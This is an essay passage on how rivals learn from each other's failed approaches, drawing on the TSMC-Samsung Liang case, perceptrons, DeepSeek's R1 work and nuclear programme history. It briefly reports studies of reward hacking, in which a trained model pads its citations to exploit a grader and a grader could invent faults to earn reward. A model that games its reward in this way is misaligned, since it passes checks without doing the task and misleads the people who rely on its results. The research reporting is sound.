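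*The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015) uses the confidential judgments from both trials to trace what happened next. In August 2009 Liang became a visiting professor at Samsung-backed Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. He spent 340 of the next 630 days in the country, although he taught only one three-hour course a week. A Korean law firm hired by TSMC found that he was teaching at Samsung's institute, inside a factory complex, and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees.

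His agreement not to compete with TSMC expired in February 2011. That July he became chief technology officer of Samsung's processor division, and five former TSMC colleagues joined him at Samsung. TSMC sued him late that year.

TSMC's main technical evidence was a report by outside experts, who used electron microscopes to compare four generations of chips from TSMC, Samsung and IBM. The industry names each generation after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Samsung had originally got its technology from IBM, and its 65-nanometre chips looked like IBM's and quite unlike TSMC's. But its 45-, 32- and 28-nanometre chips looked more and more like TSMC's.

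The report listed seven key features that were nearly identical at Samsung and TSMC. For example, the silicon-germanium in one part of Samsung's 28-nanometre transistors had a diamond shape, like TSMC's, whereas IBM's was U-shaped. The experts said the companies' next generation of transistors, which Samsung called 14 nanometres and TSMC called 16, might be hard to tell apart by structure alone.

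The first judgment ordered Liang not to reveal TSMC's trade secrets or information about its research staff. It let him keep working for Samsung because his non-compete agreement had expired, according to *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a summary by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO. In May 2014 the appeal judges barred him from working for Samsung in any capacity until the end of 2015. Chen quotes their reason as "fears that TSMC's trade secrets were infringed". Taiwan's Supreme Court dismissed Liang's appeal in August 2015, four months before the ban ended.

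The Liang litigation was the first time a Taiwanese court had kept an executive away from a competitor after a non-compete agreement had expired. The Taiwanese lawyers' article *不可避免揭露原則於我國實務* (2026) ("The inevitable disclosure doctrine in Taiwanese practice") explains that the Intellectual Property Court also discussed an American doctrine called inevitable disclosure. Under that doctrine, a company can ask a court to keep a former employee out of a job in which he could not help using its secrets, even if it can't show that he has misused any. The doctrine suits knowledge that a person carries in his head, but it is not part of Taiwan's trade secrets law.

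Press accounts differ on whether the case established that Liang had leaked secrets. Patterson (2015), in *TSMC Wins Lawsuit Against Ex-Employee Now at Samsung*, described him as having leaked secrets that included 28-nanometre technology. PC World's *TSMC wins case in trade secret battle with Samsung* said only that he had allegedly passed on secrets. The court orders concerned what he might do in future.

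By then Samsung had pulled ahead. It began mass production of its 14-nanometre chips in December 2014, at least six months before TSMC expected to produce its equivalent. TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, admitted that "we have fallen a little behind." The brokerage CLSA predicted that TSMC would miss 80% of Apple's new orders and lose more than $1 billion. But Apple split production of its next iPhone processor between the two companies and gave the one after that to TSMC alone.

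### Could advice about dead ends explain Samsung's progress?

Liang could have helped Samsung a great deal without giving it a recipe. After 17 years at TSMC, he would have known many materials and designs that engineers there had tried and rejected, and he could have steered Samsung's engineers away from them just by commenting on their plans.

The similarity of the chips suggests that Samsung learned more than that. Suppose each of the seven matching features could be built in three reasonable ways. If Samsung chose at random, it would match TSMC on all seven about once in 2,187 tries. If Liang ruled out one wrong option for each feature, the chance would rise to one in 128. A match would still be unlikely unless Samsung was also told what to do or had some other source.

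The similarities could have other sources. Samsung could have examined TSMC's chips under a microscope, as TSMC's experts did with Samsung's, though this would have shown the finished structure and not the steps needed to make it. The physics of small transistors may also have pushed both companies towards the same designs. In addition, the experts were looking for similarities on behalf of one side in a lawsuit.

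The dates also make it unlikely that Liang accounts for much of the resemblance in the 45-nanometre generation. Samsung used that process to make Apple's A4 chip, which went on sale in the first iPad in April 2010, only eight months after he started teaching in Korea. Chipmakers take years to develop a process.

The strongest hint that Liang advised Samsung on what to avoid is how it reached 14 nanometres. NKUST's *談台積電叛將說* ("On calling him TSMC's traitor"), an essay on a Taiwanese university's website, says that Liang took Samsung straight from 28 to 14 nanometres, skipping the troubled 20-nanometre generation. Samsung did sell some 20-nanometre chips in 2014, so it didn't skip that generation entirely, but it moved on quickly.

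Liang could not have learned at TSMC how 20-nanometre production would turn out, because he left about five years before TSMC began it. But he could have concluded from the FinFET research that the older flat transistors would leak too much power at that size and weren't worth much more effort. If so, he took with him a judgement about where a line of work was heading, which is harder for a court to identify than a stolen formula.

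Liang joined the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2017, and six years later Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip. SMIC was the second lagging chipmaker to advance quickly after hiring him. But companies that recruit someone like Liang are usually also spending heavily to catch up, so his contribution is hard to separate from the effect of that spending.

TSMC now faces a similar problem with Lo Wei-jen, who received one of the two posts Liang had wanted in 2006. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reports that TSMC sued Lo that November, saying he had very likely passed its secrets to Intel.

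### What studies of job moves have measured

In a 1999 study, Almeida and Kogut looked for the effects of mobility across the semiconductor industry. They started from important patents and traced where later patents citing them came from. Because chip companies cluster in a few places, they compared the citing patents with similar ones that did not cite the originals. In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, citations came from nearby companies more often than the clustering would explain. Using the career histories of leading patent holders, they found that engineers who changed employers within a region helped spread this knowledge.

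Patent citation studies support the general claim that knowledge moves with people, but they can't show how much of that knowledge concerns failures. A citation shows that an inventor knew of an earlier patent. Patents describe inventions that worked, so there is no patent to count when an engineer talks a new employer out of a bad idea.

Michigan had long banned the enforcement of non-compete agreements, but in 1985 it repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while reforming its antitrust law. In a 2009 paper, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming compared Michigan's inventors with inventors in other states that still did not enforce these agreements. They found that Michigan's inventors became less likely to change employers after the repeal. The effect was larger for inventors who specialised in a narrow field and for those whose skills were tied to their own company.

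Narrow specialists probably know the most about a field's dead ends, and their knowledge is most useful to a direct competitor. Non-compete agreements therefore seem to hinder the job moves that would best spread knowledge of failures.

### Does the knowledge go stale, or fail to fit?

A researcher's knowledge may lose its value soon after she changes labs. Agarwal says the problems he works on are always problems with the current version of the model, and if he misses a deadline, he doesn't know whether the next version will have them. A new hire who explains why a fix failed on last spring's model may be describing a weakness that no longer exists.

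Other knowledge lasts longer. DeepSeek's discovery that R1's training method did little for small models would have been useful to a rival through several generations of models. Habits of judgement last longer still. Chekhov's refusal to trust the first stable figure did not depend on a particular crystal. In chipmaking, Samsung first produced 14-nanometre chips nearly six years after Liang left TSMC, and TSMC still thought his knowledge dangerous enough to go to court over.

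A researcher's knowledge may also apply better at her old lab than at her new one. Google trains its models mainly on its own chips, for example, while most of its rivals have relied heavily on Nvidia's. A method that is too slow on one kind of chip may be fast enough on another, and a change that made training unstable with one company's code and data may cause no trouble with another's.

Evidence from Wall Street suggests this loss can be large. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) followed star analysts, who research companies for investors, as they changed employers. On average, their performance fell at once and stayed lower for at least five years. Those who moved with colleagues, or to a firm with better resources, showed no significant drop. Much of their apparent skill had depended on the people and systems around them. This could be one reason AI companies like to hire several people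 from the same team, as Meta did with OpenAI's researchers and Samsung may have done with Liang's colleagues.

However, the analysts' results measure how well people do their own jobs, and advice may carry over to a new lab better than performance does. An engineer who struggles with Birch's code for six months can still tell her colleagues in her first week that Alder tried weekly blocks and gave up. They can ask what data, chips and block sizes Alder used, and judge whether the same problem is likely to arise at Birch.

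## When is a reported dead end wrong?

Birch often cannot ask such questions. If it hears only that Alder's weekly blocks failed, it may conclude that adding blocks doesn't work, even though Alder tested only one design, at one size, with one set of settings.

A good idea can fail a test because of a bug, or because the lab used settings that suit the old design but not the new one. The test may be too small, as DeepSeek's first tests of R1's training method were. The comparison may also be unfair, because the lab is testing a rough first version of an idea against a method it has refined for years.

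An approach that fails in one form can work after a small change. *ViStep-RL* (2026) trained a model to carry out long tasks from images. With no reward for progress along the way, the model scored 23.8% on a set of 500 tasks. Rewarding it at every step for its total progress so far lowered the score to 22.6%, because this rewarded the model again for work it had already done. Rewarding only new progress gave a score of 25.8%. A lab that tried only rewarding total progress would have reported that rewarding progress doesn't help.

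### How much should one failure count?

Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of being good, and a test misses a good idea 30% of the time but never passes a bad one. Out of 1,000 such ideas, 100 are good. The test passes 70 of the good ideas and fails the other 30, along with all 900 bad ones. Only 30 of the 930 failed ideas are good, so an idea that has failed once has about a 3% chance of being good. That chance falls to 1% after a second independent failure and 0.3% after a third.

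The third figure assumes that the labs' mistakes are unrelated, but labs use much of the same open-source code, similar data and the same benchmarks, and their researchers read the same papers. Suppose that half of all misses come from a flaw that every lab shares, such as a bug in a common software library. Then the shared flaw has a 15% chance of making every lab miss a good idea. Three failures would then leave a 1.7% chance that the idea is good, nearly six times the earlier figure. Even a hundred failures would leave a 1.6% chance, because repeating the test doesn't remove the shared flaw.

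The last column of the table shows how many tests a good idea must be worth to justify one more test. The figures are based on a new test that avoids any shared flaw and catches a good idea 70% of the time.

| What has happened | Chance the idea is good | Smallest worthwhile prize |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 10% | 14 |
| One failure | 3.2% | 44 |
| Three failures, half of misses shared | 1.7% | 85 |
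| Three independent failures | 0.3% | 478 |

Gossip makes it easy to count one test several times. If Birch hears from three people that weekly blocks don't work, they may all be describing Alder's single test. In that case, the chance that weekly blocks do work is 3.2%, and Birch would be badly wrong to treat it as 0.3%.

### Why Germany gave up on graphite

Rivals can make the same mistake even when war keeps them from comparing notes. In the early 1940s, German and American physicists both wanted to build a nuclear reactor, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce.

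In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured how far neutrons travelled through a sphere of Siemens graphite, the purest that German industry made in large quantities. They calculated an absorption of 9.2 millibarns, a measure of how readily an atom captures a neutron. When they burned some of the graphite and tested the ash, impurities accounted for only 1.7 of this, so they attributed the remaining 7.5 to the carbon itself. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, and Bothe concluded that carbon was hardly usable.

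The ash had misled them because Siemens graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, and much of the boron escaped as gas during the burning. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives the true figure for pure carbon as about 3.2. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron within months. But in February 1942 an army review ruled carbon out, on the grounds that making it any purer was "practically impossible". The German physicists concentrated on heavy water and never got a reactor to work.

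The Americans nearly made the same mistake. Within two weeks of Bothe's test, Enrico Fermi at Columbia University burned American graphite and also found less than half the absorption he expected in the ash. Both sides relied on a 1935 measurement of how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The value was too low, which made their absorption figures about 20% too high.

Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard suspected that boron was escaping. A physicist at the supplier, National Carbon, told him that any such loss would be small, reasoning much as Bothe had. Szilard kept pressing the manufacturers anyway. In the winter of 1941–42, American physicists visited a small Pennsylvania company that made graphite from unusually pure petroleum coke. With that coke and hotter furnaces, manufacturers could make graphite good enough for Fermi's reactor, which reached a self-sustaining chain reaction in December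 1942.

Historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German project, blamed it after the war and said that air between the blocks had spoiled the measurement. The historian Mark Walker disputed this account. Park and colleagues found no sign that air gaps had distorted the result, and they argue that shortages were decisive. Their corrected figure for Siemens graphite is 7.7, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American kinds. Imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and Germany was short of coke even for making steel. On this view, Bothe was right about the graphite that Germany could make, even though he was wrong about carbon.

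In its review, the army acknowledged the boron and still rejected carbon, which supports this view. But the error may have discouraged people from looking for something better. In March 1942 Hanle reported a sugar almost free of boron, which would have made a good sample for measuring pure carbon. He added that the measurement was probably worthwhile only if anyone was still considering carbon.

A rival who heard about the German result would have needed to know whether the problem was graphite itself or the sample tested. In February 1941 even Szilard thought heavy water and beryllium looked more promising than graphite. If he had also heard that the Germans had ruled graphite out, the Americans might have stopped looking before they found the Pennsylvania coke.

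### What Minsky and Papert proved about neural networks

Bothe had at least measured the material he rejected, whereas neural networks went out of favour partly because of an untested judgement.

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on perceptrons that have one layer of adjustable connections and in which each unit takes input from only a small part of the image. Such a perceptron cannot determine, for example, whether the number of dots in an image is odd or even.

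In the smallest case, the machine must answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single-layer network adds up its weighted inputs and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. If each input alone is enough to pass the threshold, both together will too, so the network wrongly answers yes when both are on.

Researchers knew before Minsky and Papert's book came out that one extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem, but they lacked a good way to train networks with several adjustable layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about these networks, and they allowed that somebody might yet find a way to train them.

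Many people nevertheless read the book as proof that the approach was finished. In a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the mathematics did not require this reading. He attributed the reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit symbols and rules and by then had the funding and authority in the field. Minsky and Papert belonged to that camp. Papert later acknowledged that they were driven partly by seeing money and effort go into what they considered misleading uses of neural networks.

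The decline had causes besides the book. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had dropped neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Widrow later said the book's proofs concerned much simpler machines than the ones his group had been working on. Rosenblatt carried on but could not get the money for larger machines, and he died in 1971.

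Interest in neural networks revived in the late 1980s, after researchers popularised backpropagation, which trains networks with many layers by passing the error backwards through them. Papert himself conceded that neural networks had become the new favourite, according to The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers.

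The field might not have advanced much faster without the verdict against perceptrons. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the US Office of Naval Research, doubted that a larger perceptron would have achieved anything with the hardware of the time. An approach can be a dead end in one decade and work in a later one because computing has become cheaper.

### What became of R1's rejected methods

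In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that process reward models and tree search had failed when it developed R1. Ten months later, it was again using a learned grader to train a model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) explains that a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and that a proof often has no final answer for a program to check.

The new grader avoids many of the earlier problems. It scores each proof as a whole (0, 0.5 or 1), so nobody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Mathematicians scored the first proofs, but by the last two rounds of training the labelling was automatic.

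The grader could also earn full reward by guessing that a proof deserved a zero and inventing the faults, so Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real. That model's average quality score for the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. DeepSeek also retrained the grader in each round, though its R1 paper had cited the resources needed for such retraining as a drawback of process reward models.

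The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition where the best human scored 90. It had far more computing time than a contestant would, but mathematicians checked its proofs.

This does not make the earlier report wrong. The failure concerned grading individual steps, mostly on problems whose answers a program could check, and checking the answer is still simpler there. Other groups have kept working on step-by-step grading. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a way to avoid the cost of human labels by having a model check each step several times and combining its judgements. *PRO-Step* (2026) extends step-by-step grading to tasks in which a model has to look things up.

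DeepSeek's warning that models learn to exploit the grader has held up well. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the grader makes no mistakes. A small model had to cite the smallest set of features that justified its answer, and a program scored the citations exactly. The reward gave more weight to including every necessary feature than to leaving out unnecessary ones. Within 25 training steps, the model was padding its citations. Its reward rose slightly, while the share of answers with exactly the right set fell from 58% to 33%.

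Tree search has made less progress as a training method. *DeepSearch* used it only on problems its model usually got wrong, which reduced the computation needed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 63% on a set of mathematics tests and needed 5.7 times less chip time than simply training for longer.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, acknowledge that training with tree search has often brought only modest gains. They blame the bonus that the search gives to rarely visited branches so that it doesn't keep exploring the same one. Visits to a position are easy to count in chess, but a language model can phrase the same line of reasoning in many ways, and the search treats each wording as new. In one example, the search had explored a derivation eight times and still gave a reworded copy the same bonus as a different approach.

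Zhang and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate of how familiar the reasoning is, based on the model's internal activations. Compared with ordinary tree search, this raised average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks by 5.0 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model.

If ordinary counting also held back DeepSeek's search, its failure is weaker evidence against tree search than it seemed. But DeepSeek blamed other problems, including the huge number of possible continuations. The two later studies used models roughly 100 to 450 times smaller than R1, so neither shows that tree search would have worked at R1's scale.

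### Can known dead ends herd labs onto one path?

R1's recipe spread quickly, along with DeepSeek's report that the alternatives had failed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a review question on why R1 doesn't use a process reward model. One of the four reasons in its answer is that rewarding each step would have kept the model from learning to correct itself. DeepSeek did not give that reason when it reported the failure, and it warned that its failures did not rule the method out.

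Labs have also converged on similar methods. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, trained its Mellum 2 model with a variant of R1's algorithm. It used only rewards that a program can check, partly to avoid the noise of a learned grader, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). In image generation, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) finds the same four training stages in ten technical reports from leading developers. It concludes that newcomers no longer need to discover a recipe and only need to carry out the common one well.

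Labs may simply have converged on what works best. This is a problem if they have all dropped a good idea because of one misleading test. Suppose three labs face 100 ideas, ten of them good, and each test misses a good idea 30% of the time. If every lab tests every idea independently, they run 300 tests and find an average of 9.7 good ideas. If they share their results and drop an idea after its first failure, they run only 100 tests but find an average of seven, and nobody tests the other three again.

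Sharing is still better if the labs have other ideas to try. If they used the 200 tests they save on 200 new ideas of the same quality, they would find another 14 good ones. Losing good ideas matters more when new ideas are scarce, or when one of the abandoned ideas is worth far more than the rest, as neural networks turned out to be.

A newcomer that hasn't heard an idea was abandoned may try it and succeed, but on average it does worse for not knowing. In the table above, a newcomer that still believes in the original 10% chance will run the test for a prize of 30, although the true chance justifies the test only for a prize of 44 or more. The newcomer has an advantage only if its test differs from the ones that failed, for example because it uses other data or much more compute. It may also have the idea to itself for a while, which makes the prize larger.

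A lab that knows why an approach failed can get the same advantage as one that never heard of the failure, by trying again when the reason no longer applies. DeepSeek knew what had gone wrong with its graders and built a better one within a year. A rival that had heard only that graders don't work would not have known what to change.

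## How much did knowing what worked and what failed speed later nuclear programmes?

Historians know more about how countries caught up in nuclear weapons than about how AI labs catch up with one another, because governments have opened many of their archives. The Soviet Union saw that the American bomb worked, read an official American book on the project, and received secret documents from spies. France and Britain had different combinations of help, and each case gives some idea of what a follower gains.

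### The Smyth Report

The American government released the physicist Henry Smyth's book on 12 August 1945, six days after it bombed Hiroshima. Smyth wanted citizens to know enough to judge nuclear policy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the book to set a clear limit on what the project's scientists could discuss. They could repeat only what was in it.

Smyth and Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, agreed on a rule for what to include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to pass at least one of four tests:

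- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- Competent scientists could deduce or guess it from what they knew, given that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- A group of fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a good college laboratory within a year.

The second test allows for the existence proof. Before Hiroshima, a physicist who thought of a way to produce material for a bomb could not tell whether it would work on an industrial scale. Afterwards she knew that some method worked, and could often guess which. Smyth and Tolman treated such facts as already revealed.

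The rule kept much out of Smyth's book. In April 1945 Smyth told Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that the book could describe the problem of building the weapon in general terms, but "the approaches to solution that have been made will be omitted". This excluded both the approaches that worked and those that failed. Smyth also left out most of the chemistry and metallurgy.

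But the book did name the methods of producing bomb material that had worked. Readers could learn, for example, that the American reactors used graphite, which German physicists had given up on. Groves thought rivals would soon learn this much from the newspapers. His critics thought it was the most valuable part, since a country that started with the right methods would work out the details itself. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the publication "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Goldschmidt, who thought the book invaluable to newcomers, still thought publishing it was wise, because complete silence would have led to leaks.

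A Russian translation of the Smyth Report was typeset by mid-November 1945, and a state publisher printed about 30,000 copies in January 1946. Soviet scientists and engineers consulted it when they ran into obstacles.

The translators also compared editions. The first version, of which the army printed about 1,000 copies, contained a sentence saying that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, the American plutonium plant, from working. The edition that Princeton University Press published in September left it out. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but they put the sentence back. Its deletion had shown them which fact the Americans regretted publishing. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who studied the translation in 1948, concluded that the Soviets had gone through the book in great detail and certainly knew about the problem.

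### When did the Americans expect a Soviet bomb?

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four years. Groves disagreed, and in 1945 he told officials that the Soviets might need as long as twenty. Another estimate, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, was four or five years. Some forecasts got worse over time. According to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the "most probable date" for a Soviet bomb only weeks before the Soviets tested their first one.

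That test took place on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American one.

Groves relied partly on a shortage of uranium, claiming in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that in August 1945 the Soviets didn't know where they would get uranium. But they had never seriously looked. In 1946 they found large deposits in the part of Germany they occupied, and by 1951 about half of the more than 600,000 people in the Soviet project were mining uranium or searching for it.

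### Hiroshima, the book and the spies

Soviet spies had supplied excellent information for years before the Soviet Union made a serious effort to build a bomb. In October 1941 they sent Moscow a British government report that concluded a bomb was feasible. Soviet leaders did nothing with it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book, quotes an intelligence officer who said Beria thought the enemy wanted to draw the Soviets into spending heavily on "work which had no future".

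Stalin approved a small nuclear project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge. By the summer of 1945 he had detailed information about the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos. Yet in May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria had asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed 1,000 people at most.

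On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. He later told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Hiroshima proved that a bomb could work, and Beria could not dismiss it as a trick the way he could a stolen document. But Hiroshima was also a threat, so Stalin's reaction doesn't show how much he would have spent if he had only learned that a bomb could work.

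Spying influenced how the Soviets used the resources they committed in response to Hiroshima. Kurchatov wrote that the stolen information let his project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". He couldn't tell most of his colleagues where it came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings, and they admired his intuition. They then did the research themselves, which checked the information but used up some of the time it had saved. Kurchatov and the chief designer, Yulii Khariton, decided to copy the American bomb for their first one because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

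The Smyth Report was less detailed than the spies' documents, but anybody on the project could read it to learn which methods had worked for the Americans. No historian seems to have estimated how much time the report alone saved.

Carnegie Quarterly gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate of when the Soviets could have built a bomb without spying, between about sixteen months and a little over three years later than they did. MiGFlug, a weaker source, says historians credit spying with saving one to two years. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress put the saving at eighteen months or more. All these estimates compare the Soviet project with the same project minus its spies, so they exclude any time saved by knowing about Hiroshima or reading the Smyth Report.

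A year or two is not much more time than the Soviets gained from a single find of uranium. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that the uranium saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

Kurchatov also could not predict from the stolen information how long the work would take. He first promised a bomb for 1947, but the Soviets finished two years late despite having much of the information they needed. His engineers had to shut down the first production reactor for a year, and they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

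The spies also make the American forecasts harder to judge. Without the spies, going by the 1951 or 1952 estimate, the Soviets would have tested a bomb between five and a half and seven and a half years after the Americans. The CIA's date of mid-1953 would then have been six months to two and a half years too late, and Bush and Conant's forecast would have been at least a year and a half too early. Bush and Conant may have looked so accurate partly because of spies they didn't know about.

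### The Soviets receive a dead end

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start nuclear fusion and can be far more powerful. In April 1946 Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos about the Super, an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb. He left for Britain that summer and passed what he knew to the Soviets in 1948.

In 1950, after President Truman had ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to develop a hydrogen bomb, new calculations showed that the early design, known as the Super, would not work. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, drew on a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952, partly declassified at their request. Bethe wrote that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong, and that if the Soviets had based a programme on information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, "it must have led to the same failure". In early 1951 the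 Americans found an approach that worked, through what Bethe called a series of accidents.

Fuchs had given the Soviets an approach to the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew that it would fail. In 1948 the Soviets set up two groups to study the bomb, which created something close to an experiment on how useful his material was. Yakov Zeldovich's group received the material, while Igor Tamm's group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov, did not.

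Sakharov soon had a different idea, the Sloika, which the Soviets worked on alongside the Tube, their own version of the Super. They tested the Sloika successfully in August 1953. The Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov later wrote that they gave up the Tube early in 1954, about four years after the Americans had lost confidence in the Super. The Americans had kept their failure secret, so the Soviets had to find out for themselves that the approach didn't work.

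American experts dismissed the Sloika as a dead end because its power could not be increased without limit, as that of later hydrogen bombs could. But Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, argue from Soviet documents released in the preceding decade that struggling with the Sloika's limits led Soviet scientists to the principle behind modern hydrogen bombs. The scientists first wrote down this principle in January 1954 and tested it in November 1955.

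Not everyone accepts that the Soviets found this principle on their own. According to Physics Today's *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, the former intelligence chief Vladimir Barkovsky said at a conference in Russia that Fuchs had supplied it. Fuchs had worked on a design that used an early version of the principle, and he gave the Soviets a detailed account of the design. Hirsch and Mathews suggested that Soviet scientists could instead have worked out the principle from the fallout of the first American test in 1952.

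The later documents are evidence against both explanations. Holloway says the Soviets were not sure that the 1952 test had involved fusion. In November 1955 Kurchatov, Khariton and others told the Soviet leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had the same idea, though they thought it likely. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Russian security services would probably have claimed the credit if they could, since doing so would have discredited Sakharov, who became a famous dissident. Holloway thinks an American test in spring 1954 prompted the Soviet breakthrough, but the January note came earlier, so the test can at most have made the work more urgent.

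American announcements influenced the Soviets more clearly than American science did. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria did nothing. Truman announced the American programme on 31 January 1950, and by the end of February Stalin had signed the orders for a Soviet one. The Soviets were responding to what a rival intended to do, not to proof that a hydrogen bomb was possible, since no American yet knew how to build one.

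### France and the British hint

Knowing that a hydrogen bomb could be built was not enough to make each country faster than the last at getting there from an atomic bomb. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) gives the time between each country's first atomic and first hydrogen bomb tests. The United States took just over seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain four years and seven months, China less than three years, and France eight and a half, from February 1960 to August 1968. The Soviet figure counts the Sloika as a hydrogen bomb, and would be just over six years if it counted only the 1955 weapon.

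Pierre Billaud directed the French weapons-design centre at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966. He recalls that his team began with many advantages over the Americans of 1948. They knew that hydrogen bombs worked and what fuel the bombs used. They had powerful American computers and knew roughly the size, weight and power of the weapons that NATO kept in Europe. But the defence ministry refused to pay for hydrogen-bomb research, because the armed forces wanted simpler weapons sooner and feared for their conventional budgets.

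In 1966, President de Gaulle began to press for a hydrogen bomb by 1968. The leading theorist at Limeil, Luc Dagens, had two designs of his own, which Billaud considered a wrong path. In April 1967 their colleague Michel Carayol wrote a short paper containing the principle the Americans had found in 1951. Almost nobody acted on it. Dagens told Billaud that it must work, then went back to his own designs. Billaud found the proposal strange and did not encourage it, which he says he greatly regrets.

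By the spring of 1967, French scientists had come up with the right idea but did not know which of their ideas it was. In early September, about twenty scientists and engineers met and scheduled tests of all three designs for the following summer.

Sir William Cook, who had led Britain's hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s, told a French military attaché at embassy parties in London that the French should look for something simpler. Billaud and Journé report that on 19 September, two weeks after the French meeting, information from Cook confirmed Carayol's approach. The French successfully tested their first hydrogen bomb eleven months later.

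A hint like this can be very short, since a single word is enough to pick one of three designs. The French also learned from it which two designs they could drop. But the hint was useful only because Carayol had already worked out the design it pointed to.

The hint may not have saved much time. Carayol's design was already scheduled for the summer of 1968, so the French would probably have learned that it worked at about the same time anyway. The hint more likely let them concentrate on one design and lowered the risk that a half-hearted test would fail and discredit a good idea. Billaud also gave his account as a participant who had lost his post in 1966 and believed that others had received credit his colleagues deserved.

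### How little can a follower start with?

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two main American weapons laboratories, tried to find out how much a country could do from public information alone. It asked two young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb using only unclassified sources. One soon left, and a third physicist replaced him. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and Livermore's specialists told them what the result would have been.

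Livermore's Nth Country Experiment ended in 1967 after about three person-years of work over two and a half years. Experts judged that the resulting bomb design would have worked, with a power similar to the Hiroshima bomb's.

The physicists knew that a bomb was possible and which general types had succeeded, so they never had to spend time on approaches that had failed in the war. Whenever they proposed an experiment, specialists gave them reliable results, which a real country would have had to get by building equipment and would sometimes have misread. They also didn't have to produce any bomb material, a task that had taken most of the Manhattan Project's money and workers. Their work shows that design was not the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that a small team could build a bomb.

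Scott Kemp, a specialist in nuclear security, studied the obstacle that Livermore had left out in a 2014 article in the journal *International Security*. He examined how twenty countries had developed gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for reactors or weapons. He concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s quality without foreign help or materials that other countries could block. Small teams had often done so within a few years. Kemp argued that governments should therefore rely less on controlling technology and more on removing countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

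The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge during the war in favour of other methods. Anyone who concluded from this that centrifuges were impractical would have missed what became the most practical way of enriching uranium.

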